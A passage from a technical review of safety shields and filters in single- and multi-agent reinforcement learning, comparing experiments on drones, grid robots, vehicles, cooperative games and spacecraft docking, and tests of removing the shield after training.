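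The shield is a predictive safety filter. Instead of checking how quickly the drone is approaching a boundary, it looks for a complete escape plan, 50 times a second:

1. It predicts the states the drone could reach over the next 20 steps, allowing for a bounded error in its model.
2. It accepts only plans that keep all these states within the limits and end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely.
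3. Among these plans, it picks the one whose first command is closest to the proposal. It executes that command and then plans again.

The experiment varied whether the filter corrected the training actions, whether the reward included a penalty for the squared size of the correction, and whether each episode could start from any permitted state or only from one where the filter could find a plan. The starting state matters because a drone can be inside the permitted area but flying too fast to stay there.

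The researchers trained five agents for each combination and evaluated all of them with the filter on. Safe starting states made learning much faster and improved the final return. The penalty also raised the return and made the drone's commands smoother. Combining all three changes gave the highest return and the fewest violations during training.

Agents trained with filtered actions and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than agents with ordinary training, and they needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. However, each training step took five times as long with all three changes, so passing 200 would have taken about twice as much computation. The extra computation is worthwhile on a real drone, where every crash costs money, but not in a simulator that is inexpensive to run.

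### How large the penalty should be

The next table shows how the result depends on the penalty's weight. The filter is on during evaluation in every row, even for agents trained without it. "Command change" measures how abruptly the commands vary, and lower values mean smoother flight. The real flights were a separate task with a maximum return of 375, so values are comparable only within a column.

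| Training | Simulated return | Command change | Real return | Command change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | not flown | not flown |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
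| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 305.5 | 154.0 |
| All three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | not flown | not flown |

*Safety Filtering While Training* does not report how often the filter overrode the agents. The nearest substitute is command change, which rises when an agent repeatedly tries to exceed a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it. Command change fell steadily as the weight increased. Between weights of 0.1 and 10, the simulated return changed little relative to its standard deviations of about 14, and only the weight of 100 clearly reduced performance.

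For the real flights, the agents trained in a simulator with added noise and varied dynamics. Each policy flew a Crazyflie five times. A weight of 1 again gave the highest return, 20% higher than that of the agent trained with neither filter nor penalty.

Training without the filter but with a penalty for violations achieves much of this gain. The advantage of filtered training over the best agents trained this way is less than 2% in both simulation and real flight. The stronger argument for filtered training is safety while the agent learns. In simulation, 0.2% of training steps broke a constraint, against 67% for the best unfiltered agents. Some violations remained because the researchers softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution.

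An agent trained this way may come to depend on the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* argues that this is not a problem if the filter also runs in operation. Some of the paper's policies did far worse without the filter, so the returns in the table reflect the performance of the policy and the filter together.

The drone's tolerance for different weights does not carry over to other tasks. In Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum experiment, a weight of 2 ruined the return. Weights are also hard to compare across studies, because the size of a squared correction depends on the units of the action, and its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Kushwaha and Biron reduce the dependence on units by dividing each correction by half the action's range before squaring it. They chose a weight of 0.3 on CartPole and kept it for all their other tasks.

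### Recorded actions in later experiments

Kushwaha and Biron repeated the comparison of recorded actions for SAC, training one set of critics on proposed actions and another on executed actions. They used the same override penalty and five runs for each of eight tasks.

| Task | Return, proposed actions | Return, executed actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 136 | 136 |
| CartPole, tracking | 136 | 115 |
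| Quadrotor 2D, hovering | 218 | 217 |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 214 | 214 |
| Quadrotor 3D, hovering | 223 | 223 |
| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 213 | 213 |
| Walker | 2540 | 2621 |
| HalfCheetah | 2710 | 2679 |

Seven tasks show no meaningful difference, which agrees with the earlier benchmark. On CartPole tracking, the lower average comes from one run that stalled at 31, while the other four averaged about 136. The stalled agent also broke a protected constraint in 92% of its episodes, despite the filter.

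One failure in ten runs is weak evidence for using proposed actions, though Kushwaha and Biron treat the stall as a reason to prefer them. If both critics were equally likely to fail, a single failure would still occur in the executed-action group half the time. The results also do not favour the opposite advice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, since training the critic on executed actions brought no consistent gain.

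Any penalty has to be stored with the proposed action. Suppose a robot proposes a speed of 3, the filter executes 1, and the squared penalty is 4. If the tuple contains the executed speed and the penalized reward, the critic learns that driving at 1 reduces the reward by 4, even though the robot should have proposed 1. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by keeping separate records. The policy learns from proposed actions and penalized rewards, while a learned model of the robot's motion uses the executed actions, because those determined how the robot moved.

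Keeping corrections small can also help the filter stay accurate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a filter that relies on a linear approximation around the proposed action. The approximation gets worse as the correction grows, so the filter may be least accurate when an action needs the most correction. The method adds a training loss that pulls proposed actions towards their filtered versions. Such a loss is not always necessary. When Kushwaha and Biron removed a similar one from SAC but kept the reward penalty, return and safety stayed about the same or improved on nearly every task.

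### Differences that do not come from the shield

Some of the variation between learners has little to do with overrides. A PPO policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution can propose more thrust than the motors can deliver. The simulator clips these commands, so many different proposals have the same result even before the filter acts. Kushwaha and Biron avoided this with a Beta distribution, which covers only the permitted range. When they switched back to a normal distribution, PPO's return fell from 136 to 58 on CartPole balancing and from 219 to 196 on 2D quadrotor hovering. Clipping may also partly explain why continuous PPO did so much worse than discrete PPO under replacement in the earlier benchmark, which did not test for this effect.

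The reward function can also favour one algorithm. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a shield benefits on-policy learners more than off-policy ones, but the reward values in their docking tasks were chosen with PPO in mind. They acknowledge that this helps explain why SAC struggled.

With the same algorithm, the same penalty can raise the success rate on one task and lower it on a similar one. In the docking experiments, the penalty for PPO agents was 0.001 points for every step on which the shield intervened. With the backup controller active, agents in the two-dimensional task docked successfully 92% of the time without the penalty and 73% with it, while in three dimensions the rate was 50% without it and 89% with it. A designer who had tested only the two-dimensional version would probably have dropped a penalty that worked well in three dimensions. However, ten training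 runs per setting leave a lot of room for chance, and Hamilton and colleagues found that the random seed strongly affected what an agent learned.

### From one robot to a team

In all these experiments, the overrides depend on the robot's own proposals, and no other agent is learning at the same time. The experiments therefore isolate what an agent learns from its own overrides and provide no evidence about what it learns from a teammate's.

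Comparing learning tuples could not detect that effect even if it were large, because the blue robot's naive and safe action tuples are identical when the shield overrides only the orange robot.

The results are still useful for the robot whose action the shield changed. If orange learns with PPO, its policy update should use the proposed action. If it learns with SAC, which action is recorded probably matters little. The penalty weight is harder to transfer, because it was tuned on a single robot, where penalties could not depend on a teammate's proposals.

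## Experiments on teams trained under a shield

Only experiments on teams can measure how overriding one agent's action affects what the other agents learn. Most of these experiments report the team's reward and collision rate. Both depend on the penalty for collisions, which actions the shield blocks, and whether the shield was still correcting actions during the test, as well as what the agents learned.

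### Two robots on four grid maps

In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their shields on four grid maps named ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. On each map, two robots had to reach their targets without colliding. Each robot lost 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other robot, and gained 100 for reaching its target. The robots trained for 1,000 episodes with CQ-learning, a form of Q-learning in which an agent ignores its teammate except in states where it has detected a conflict. When the shield overrode a robot's action, the robot received the fixed penalty. The paper does not state whether the robot's learning tuple contained the proposed or the executed action.

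Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same maps to test shields that need no communication. Their method converts a centralized shield into one shield per robot. For each situation, it starts from a single safe joint action, then tries to add actions for one robot at a time. It keeps an added action only if the action is safe with every action the other robot is already allowed to take, and if each robot can still work out the shield's next internal state from what it observes.

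The robots used independent tabular Q-learning for 2.5 million steps. After the shield overrode an action, each robot learned from two tuples, one with the executed action and the ordinary reward, and the other with the proposed action and a penalty of 10.

The table gives the average reward in tests with the shield still on. The reward rules differ slightly between the studies, so the CQ-learning columns are not directly comparable with the Q-learning columns.

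| Map | CQ-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields | Q-learning, no shield | Q-learning, central shield | Q-learning, one shield per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 86.6 |

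In the 2021 experiments, no shielded team collided. The central shield raised the reward on three maps and lowered it slightly on Pentagon. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable.

The largest gain by far, 44 points, came on the MIT map. Very little of it came from avoiding collision penalties. Unshielded independent Q-learners on SUNY are reported to have had 72.6 collisions, which would have meant over 2,000 points in penalties if they had all happened in one episode, but those learners averaged −160. The reported collisions therefore appear to be totals over ten test episodes. If so, the unshielded CQ-learners lost less than 3 points per episode to collisions on the MIT map. The rest of the gain came from how the robots moved. They needed 43 steps without the shield and 28 with it, when 18 would have been enough.

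It is less clear that the shield taught them to do better. In the same study, two unshielded independent Q-learners earned 77.3 on the MIT map and did not collide in the tests, so changing the algorithm helped more than adding a shield. The advantage is also missing from the results of Melcer and colleagues, whose robots trained for much longer. The shield may speed up a learner that is still far from a good policy but make little difference after enough training. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different algorithms.

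On the MIT map, robots with factored shields scored 36 points less than robots with the central shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute weaker policies under factored shields to the delay when robots switch between shields. But the robots needed only 1.6 more steps, which lowered their score by 1.6 points. Something else, perhaps collisions with walls, must account for most of the difference.

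Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither of their shielding methods is consistently better. The results for fixed starting positions in the table support this, but those for random starts support it less. With random starts on SUNY, the robots earned 73.1 under separate shields and 78.1 under the central shield, a gap of almost three standard errors. On Pentagon, they earned 80.3 and 88.4. The separate shields permit nearly as many joint actions on average, 22.07 of the 25 against 23.30, but they remove most of these actions when the robots are close together, which is also when the robots most need to coordinate.

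### Two particles with momentum

Melcer and colleagues also trained two agents with DQN in a task where stopping takes time. Each agent controls a particle on a grid, and each push adds to the particle's velocity. One particle has to get past the other without colliding with it or moving more than ten cells away. In the harder version, the agents observe only their relative position, not their relative velocity, but the shield can infer the velocity from successive positions.

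| What the agents observe | Start | Central shield | One shield per agent | No shield | Violations per 100 episodes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | fixed | 70.9 | 82.8 | 67.8 | 34 |
| Position | random | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 116 |
| Position and velocity | fixed | 91.6 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 3 |
| Position and velocity | random | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 3 |

With random starts and no velocity information, the team under the central shield received more than twice the reward of the unshielded team, but most of the difference came from penalties. Each violation carried a 30-point penalty, and the unshielded agents lost about 35 points per episode this way. Adding these points back gives them 68, close to the shielded team's 70.8. With fixed starts, the same correction gives the unshielded agents 78, which is more than the team under the central shield received. The shield prevented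 violations, but these results give little reason to think that the agents under it learned to do the task better.

Separate shields permit slightly fewer joint actions than a single shield for the whole team, yet teams trained under them earned about ten points more when velocity was hidden. With random starts, the gap is over four standard errors across 50 runs. Melcer and colleagues do not explain it.

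One possible explanation, based on the theory, is that separate shields, unlike a central shield, correct each agent without regard to what the other proposes at the same step. This removes one source of the moving target problem. However, the central shield also checks joint proposals when velocity is visible, and the scores are equal in that case, perhaps because agents that observe velocity trigger too few overrides for the difference to matter. The separate shields may also have happened to exclude some poor actions. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not measure how often each agent was overruled or what it learned from its teammate's corrections.

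### Waiting at the border between shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used factored shields for their four-agent tasks, which were too large for a central shield. They combined these shields with MADDPG, an actor-critic method that gives each agent its own central critic during training. In two navigation tasks, called cross and antipodal, the agents had to reach their targets as fast as possible. Over 20,000 training episodes, shielded teams never collided, while unshielded teams collided about 207 times in the cross task and 14,419 times in the antipodal task.

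The shielded and unshielded teams earned similar rewards in the cross task, but the unshielded team earned more in the antipodal task. That does not mean the shield impaired learning. The shield enforced collision avoidance, but the reward function gave it little weight, deducting only 1 point per collision. The unshielded team had about 0.7 collisions per episode, so it could earn more by taking a direct route even if its agents sometimes hit each other.

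Factored shields can also cause unnecessary delays. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes an agent that wants to enter a cell just as another agent leaves it for an area under a different shield. The move is safe if the other agent gets out in time. But the shields do not share information, so the first agent's shield has no way to check whether the neighbouring shield will let the other agent in, and it blocks the move. The blocked agent then waits and, in both studies, receives the override penalty, so its data link a harmless move to a penalty.

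Xiao and colleagues let shields merge when agents come close to each other and split when they move apart. Each shield covers only a limited number of future steps, so a program can construct it while the agents are running. On grid maps, four CQ-learners earned higher rewards and took shorter routes with merging shields than with factored shields. Their routes with merging shields were about as short as those of unshielded agents, and neither type of shield allowed a collision.

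The next experiments used a continuous space with 4, 8 or 12 agents that control their acceleration. They tested both MADDPG and DDPG, a related single-agent method in which each agent's critic doesn't take its teammates' actions as input. This comparison is relevant to the theory about independent learners. The table shows test rewards in a task where the agents have to spread out over several targets. Values closer to zero are better, and collisions are in brackets.

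| Agents | MADDPG, merging shields | DDPG, merging shields | MADDPG, collision penalty only | DDPG, collision penalty only | MADDPG, CBF filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77 | −76 | −84 (1.3) | −82 (0.9) | −75 |
| 8 | −112 | −113 | −119 (10.0) | −125 (7.7) | −118 |
| 12 | −129 | −129 | −141 (38.2) | −151 (26.5) | −138 |

Under a shield, DDPG and MADDPG earn nearly identical rewards at every team size. Without a shield, DDPG falls behind in the larger teams. This is surprising because a shield should put DDPG at a disadvantage, since an independent critic cannot distinguish an override of a teammate's action from chance.

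This is some evidence that the distortion is small in this task, although a reward that depends mainly on distance to the targets is an insensitive measure of it. The shields also stayed on during the tests and would have corrected an agent that had learned to rely on others to make room. Part of the gap between shielded teams and teams with only a collision penalty comes from the penalties that the unshielded teams incurred.

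In a further experiment, the shields used a learned model of the agents' motion instead of a known one. The share of safe steps stayed above 90%, but the shields could no longer guarantee that every step would be safe.

### Local rules that exclude the best teamwork

Blocking a safe move at a border adds a few steps. Giving each agent separate permissions can also rule out behaviour the task requires, as in Adalat and colleagues' example, where either of two agents may choose 1 but not both at once. In Pressure Plate, a larger case from their experiments, two agents stand on plates to keep two doors open while a third, the runner, crosses to the goal. Until the team reaches the goal, the runner must always have a route back.

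If the holders are free to step off their plates, the runner risks being shut in as soon as it enters a doorway. An ordinary shield therefore has to keep the runner out of both doorways and everything beyond them, so the team cannot finish the task, however well it learns. Under a contract, each holder commits to staying on its plate until the runner arrives, and the runner's shield can then let it pass.

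In two other tasks, no set of separate shields satisfies the rule. One is set in a warehouse, where an unloaded robot must not remain in front of a robot carrying a requested shelf. Whether the unloaded robot is in the way after a step depends on both robots' moves, so no fixed list of moves for one robot is safe against everything the other might do.

Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six tasks with independent Q-learning and independent PPO, in which each agent runs PPO on its own data. They ran each setting three times, for a million steps each time. The contracts use action masks, so there are no overrides and no override penalty.

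Several contracts may be safe for the same task but lead to different rewards. For a line of cars, the program examined 12,001 candidates and certified 22. For a foraging task, it certified 390 of 4,097. A bandit, which is an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, then selects contracts during training:

1. The team trains under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the bandit records the average reward.
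2. It tries every certified contract in this way.
3. From then on, it selects the contract $C$ with the highest score,

$$\hat\mu_C + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log(1 + N)}{N_C}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_C$ is the average reward under the contract, $N_C$ is the number of blocks trained under it, and $N$ is the total over all contracts. The second term raises the scores of contracts with little data, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Suppose $\beta = 1$, one contract has averaged 5 over ten blocks, and another has earned 4 in its only block. Their scores are 5.50 and 5.58, so the team trains next under the second contract, even though its average is lower.

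A contract's average can change because the agents improve while the bandit is choosing. A contract tried early may score badly only because the agents were still inexperienced. The bandit therefore multiplies the weight of old blocks by 0.95 after each new one, which halves a block's weight after about 14 more. Even with this discounting, the average measures how well the current policies perform under a contract, and those policies developed under other contracts. The bandit can therefore reject a contract that would work well only after long practice.

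Adalat and colleagues prove that the best policy available under the certified contracts is the best safe policy overall, provided at least one contract permits that policy. They do not prove that the bandit and the learners will find it. In the foraging task they set $\beta$ to 0, because the library contained safe contracts with low rewards and the bandit would have kept returning to them if it had explored further.

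In the paper's learning curves, where ordinary separate shields were possible, teams trained under contracts earned more reward than teams trained under those shields, and approached the reward of a single shielded program that chose every agent's action. Adalat and colleagues point out that a stricter contract can help by leaving the agents fewer combinations to coordinate, so the gain need not come from a contract permitting better actions. In Pressure Plate, only one contract was certified, so the bandit had no choice to make and any gain came from the commitments themselves.

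### A barrier reward, then a filter with a penalty

Xu and colleagues address how overrides affect learning more directly, because they tested their connected-vehicle policies with the filter off as well as on. They simulated 16 vehicles at a roundabout and 12 at an intersection. They trained the policies with multi-agent PPO, which uses a central critic, and all vehicles shared one policy network.

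Pre-training used a reward penalty instead of a filter. It penalized proposed actions that came too close to breaking the safety condition, using the same spare distance $B$ as the filter. $B$ is the distance that would be left between two vehicles, beyond the required clearance, if both braked to a stop. In pre-training, a step could use up at most a fifth of $B$ without penalty. If $B$ is 5 metres, the proposed actions must therefore leave at least 4, and actions that would leave only 3 fall short by 1 metre. This shortfall is divided by 2.8 metres, the most by which two vehicles at the speed limit could close in one step, so each vehicle loses 0.36 points.

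Xu and colleagues compared this reward with two others. One applied a barrier condition to the next step only, and the other penalized vehicles when they were within a few moments of colliding. They trained ten policies with each reward and tested them without a filter.

| Safety reward in pre-training | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, new map | Vehicles reaching their goal per second, training map |
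|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| Barrier, next step only | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Barrier, until standstill | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 |

A barrier that covered only the next step hardly helped, because the penalty has to come while there is still time to brake. Even the best policies collided on a map they had not trained on, so Xu and colleagues added the filter for fine-tuning.

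Each setting had 20 fine-tuning runs, one for each combination of ten deliberately unsafe starting policies and two maps. The learner stored the action each vehicle proposed, and each vehicle was penalized only for the filter's correction to its own action. The penalty was about 0.19 points when a vehicle proposed full acceleration and the filter made it brake as hard as possible.

The next table compares the results. Before fine-tuning, the policies had 0.89 collisions per kilometre when they drove without a filter.

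| Fine-tuning | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, barrier reward until standstill | 0.96 | about 0.04 |
| Xu and colleagues' filter, correction penalty | 0 | 0.04 |
| Filter that switches to braking, correction penalty | 0 | 0.04 |
| Filter with a fixed prediction horizon, correction penalty | 0 | 0.07 |
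| Filter that covers the next step only, correction penalty | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Since every filtered setting included the penalty, the informative comparison is with the barrier reward, which produced equally safe policies without a filter but with many collisions during training. The vehicles can evidently learn to propose safe actions from a well-designed penalty, and the filter's clear benefit is that it prevents crashes while they learn.

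The size of the corrections seems to matter less. With the original unsafe policies, the braking filter used its emergency manoeuvre 20 times as often as Xu and colleagues' filter did, but the policies trained under the two filters had the same collision rate.

These results don't isolate what a vehicle learns when the shield overrides a teammate. All vehicles update the same network, so a correction to one directly changes the policy of every other, and the experiment could not have tracked a teammate's learning separately.

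One result could still be interpreted this way. Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recorded roundabout traffic with vehicles controlled by their fine-tuned, filtered policies, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Human drivers entered ahead of a circulating vehicle half the time when it was 3.89 seconds away, while the policies reached the same rate at 1.39 seconds. In one scene, a vehicle enters the roundabout and forces a circulating vehicle to slow from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second.

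This resembles El Mhamdi and colleagues' example of a car that learned to follow too closely because the driver in front kept braking. A vehicle whose teammates always give way may learn to push in. A more ordinary explanation is that the vehicles broadcast their positions and routes, which makes smaller gaps safe, and that the filter contains no right-of-way rule. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training the same policy among vehicles whose filters never yield to it.

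### Teams in which only some agents have a shield

Chatterji and Acar did vary how many members of a team had a shield. They call their framework shielded multi-agent reinforcement learning (SMARL). Its shields are soft ones, which reweight the agent's action probabilities by how safe each action is:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}\;\pi(a \mid s)$$

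The designer writes a small logic program that computes $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$. "Safe" can mean that an action follows a social norm, and in these games it usually means cooperating. If the program gives an action a safety probability of 0, the player never chooses it. An additional loss term pushes the underlying network towards the actions the program rates as safe.

In the stag hunt, two players simultaneously choose to hunt stag or hare. They earn 5 each if both choose stag and 2 each if both choose hare. Pairs trained with unshielded independent PPO settled on hare and earned 1.99 per round. With a shield that ruled out hare for both players, they earned 5.00, but this only confirms that players who cannot hunt hare will hunt stag.

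A shield on one player should change the other's behaviour, because it can change the other's best action. Chatterji and Acar give a further equilibrium in which both players hunt stag 60% of the time and earn 2.6. This implies that a lone stag hunter loses 1 and a hare hunter with a stag-hunting partner earns 3. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag earns an average of $6q - 1$ and hunting hare earns $2 + q$, so stag is better when $q$ exceeds 0.6. An unshielded player whose partner always hunts stag should therefore learn to hunt stag too. Chatterji and Acar did not run this two-player experiment.

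In their experiments on partial shielding, none, some or all of a team's five players had a shield. In the public goods game, each player can keep a sum of money or put it into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor that varies around an average $\mu$, and all five players share the result equally. The shielded players always contributed.

Each unit that a player contributes returns $\mu/5$ to that player on average, whatever the others do. If $\mu$ is 2.5, each of the five players receives 0.50 from that unit, so the group gains 1.50 but the contributor loses 0.50. A shielded teammate therefore raises the unshielded players' payoffs without giving them any reason to contribute.

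Chatterji and Acar found that, for values of $\mu$ between 1 and 5, the group's total cooperation and reward rose with the number of shielded players. With two of the five players shielded, at least 40% of all choices are cooperative even if the other three never contribute, and the group's reward rises as calculated above. The increase alone is therefore not evidence that the unshielded players learned anything.

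A comparison between three versions of the experiment does provide such evidence. The players had separate networks, a shared critic, or a shared actor and critic. The shielded players contributed every time in all three versions, so with the same number of shields, any difference in cooperation must come from the unshielded players. Sharing both the actor and critic led to at least as much cooperation as the other versions, even at $\mu = 0.5$, where a contributor gets back only 0.10 per unit and the group as a whole loses. Without shields, cooperation at this value of $\mu$ stayed low.

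In this experiment, unshielded players learned to act against their own interest because their teammates had shields. They learned this through the network that the whole team shared, which the shielded players' loss term changed, and not from the effects of their teammates' actions. A designer who shields half a team and shares one policy across it is in effect training the whole team towards the shield's rules.

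The same experiment in a grid version of the stag hunt is harder to interpret. Agents move around, harvest plants for a small reward, and can bring down a stag only together. With two agents, both shielded, the strength of the shield made a large difference:

| Shield | Plants per episode | Stags | Failed solo hunts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Weak: cooperate when both are near a stag | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68 |
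| Strong: cooperate from anywhere | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 387 |

Teams of five caught more stags with each additional strong shield, and the increase was steepest when the agents shared an actor and critic. Without shields, however, fully sharing teams earned the least. Two shielded agents can hunt together without help from the rest, and unlike in the public goods game, their behaviour is not fixed. Full sharing may therefore have made the shielded agents better hunters without changing the others.

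Teams with a single shielded agent are the most informative, because that agent needs an unshielded partner to catch any stag. But a higher stag count in these teams does not prove that the partner learned to cooperate. The table shows that unshielded agents already attempt hunts that fail because no teammate joins them. A teammate that joins could make some of those hunts succeed without any change in the partner's policy. Counting the unshielded agents' attempts separately would show whether they had learned to cooperate.

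### What a change in team reward can prove

None of these six studies varies only a teammate's overrides. The last column of the table shows what varied in each.

| Study | Learners | Action recorded after a correction | Penalty | Difference between the compared teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | CQ-learning, MADDPG | not stated | constant, for the corrected agent | shields for the whole team |
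| Melcer and colleagues | independent Q-learning, DQN | both | 10, on the proposed action | shields for the whole team |
| Xiao and colleagues | CQ-learning, DDPG, MADDPG | not stated | constant, for the corrected agent | shields for the whole team |
| Adalat and colleagues | mainly independent PPO and Q-learning | no corrections, only masks | none | masks for the whole team |
| Xu and colleagues | multi-agent PPO | proposed | proportional to the vehicle's correction | filter and reward for all vehicles |
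| Chatterji and Acar | PPO and Q-learning, some with shared networks | action drawn after reweighting | loss term for shielded agents | number of shielded agents, sharing of networks |

A higher team reward under a shield shows that the team and the shield together do better at the task, as the reward function measures it. This can happen without any learning. When Xu and colleagues added their filter to the ten unsafe policies without further training, the number of vehicles reaching their goals rose from 0.87 to 1.20 per second because the vehicles no longer crashed on the way. A lower reward is also ambiguous. In the antipodal task, it could come from detours that the safety rule requires, from waiting at borders, or from agents that have learned the wrong thing about their teammates. Equal rewards don't rule out a distortion either, since a shield that stays on can hide the distortion's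 effects.

A cleaner experiment could use the corridor. The orange robot would follow a fixed policy that proposes left 40% of the time, and the blue robot would train beside it twice in simulation. In one run, the shield turns orange round whenever the two proposals conflict. In the other, there is no shield and the robots collide. The shield never corrects blue, so the runs differ only in whether it overrides orange. After training, each version of blue would be tested beside the same unshielded orange robot to count how often it drives into orange. A second pair of runs, in which orange also learns, would show how much orange's changing policy adds to the difference.

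## Removing the shield from a single trained agent

Running an agent without its shield measures what the policy has learned, whereas a test score with the shield on measures the two together. There are also practical reasons to remove a shield. *CBF-RL* points out that a humanoid robot has little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of its own state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) notes that a shield can be so cautious that it holds the agent back.

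### The removal test

A removal test compares agents trained with a shield to agents trained without one by running all their policies without a shield and counting the safety violations. The agents trained without a shield are the control group. They also commit violations, so only the difference between the groups can be attributed to the shield. Running each policy again with the shield on shows how much worse it does without the shield.

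Hamilton and colleagues ran both tests on all their agents. They call an agent dependent if it needs the shield to behave safely and complete its task. The table gives their results for PPO agents that dock a spacecraft in two dimensions, under a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer. This shield switches to a backup controller when a formula indicates that the craft is about to leave the safe set.

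| Training | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Violations per episode, shield off | Steps per episode, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 | 261 |
| No shield, violation penalty | 67% | 68% | 1.1 | 759 |
| Shield, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 | 230 |
| Shield, override penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.2 | 703 |
| Shield, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 | 18 |

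Agents trained under the shield without a penalty docked almost as often after the shield was removed, so someone measuring only docking success would have concluded that they did not depend on it. But they broke the safety rules on two thirds of their steps. Agents trained with neither a shield nor a penalty broke the rules on half of their steps, so the shield was not the main problem. Adding a penalty cut violations to about one per episode, whether or not the agents had trained with the shield.

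A penalty did not always work this well. A different shield detects danger by simulating the craft's path under the backup controller. Removing it cut the docking rate from 92% to 34% for agents trained without a penalty and from 73% to 46% for agents trained with one. In three dimensions, penalized agents docked about as often without this shield (92%) as with it (89%). Whether an agent became dependent on the shield varied with the random seed, so a removal test needs several training runs per setting.

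### Why a policy fails without its shield

A robot might have to drive down a hallway and turn left just before the end wall. During training, a filter brakes the robot whenever it approaches the wall too fast. If the robot crashes once the filter is gone, the crash could have three causes.

One problem stays hidden until the filter is removed. Because of action aliasing, the robot never learned that proposing full speed near the wall is worse than proposing the speed the filter allowed.

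Another problem is that the shield kept the agent out of some states during training. The robot may have learned to brake in time, but without the shield a small error can bring it closer to the wall, at a higher speed, than the shield ever allowed. Its network has no training data for that situation and has to extrapolate.

The third is reliance on the override. If the filter always slows the robot at the right place for the turn, the robot can do well by driving at full speed until the filter acts, and it never has to learn where the wall is. This is harmless while the filter stays on. Wu and colleagues, who keep the same filter in operation, want the policy to "cooperate with the filter", though they mean that it should avoid unnecessary overrides.

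These causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Shield on | Shield off | Test by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost | many overrides in familiar states; the critic values unsafe proposals as highly as safe ones | violations begin in familiar states | a small override penalty removes most overrides without lowering the task reward |
| Missing states | few overrides from ordinary starts, many from starts near danger | the agent enters unfamiliar states before it violates the rule | data from states near danger prevent the violations |
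| Reliance on the override | overrides recur at the same points on the route | the agent fails at those points | a small penalty changes little, and a larger one lowers the task reward, at least at first |

Hidden costs and reliance both produce many overrides, so they are hard to tell apart from override counts. A small penalty for each override separates them, because a robot that is indifferent between two proposals will switch to the one that avoids the penalty, while a robot that benefits from the override will keep triggering it.

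Gadipudi and colleagues change one part of training at a time to separate the effect of hiding the consequences of unsafe actions from the effect of states missing from training. In one version, the agent learns only from executed actions, so it never assigns a safe result to an unsafe proposal. In another, it also learns what the filter would do in artificial states close to a collision.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) provides evidence that the visited states matter. Its simulated race car learns by imitating an expert controller, not from rewards. The expert had no violations when it drove with a filter, but networks that imitated this filtered expert violated the limits in 24 of 360 episodes when they drove without one, so safe examples alone did not prevent violations.

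Cao and Borrelli then trained new networks on data from two earlier learners. Only one of these learners had repeatedly pulled its proposed actions towards the safe set during training. The same expert supplied the actions to imitate in both datasets, but the learners had driven through different states. The new networks trained on data from the learner that made safety corrections had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for those trained on the other learner's data. The figure of 110 may overstate the problem, since the original networks without safety corrections had violations in only 55. The experiment also does not show that the missing states were the ones closest to danger.

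### Snake with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test of removing the shield after training, in which agents that had trained without a shield were safer. The test used a two-player version of Snake in which each snake moves through a maze of corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before its opponent does. A snake loses if it runs into its own body or its opponent's. One snake learns with a deep Q-network, and an already trained agent controls the other.

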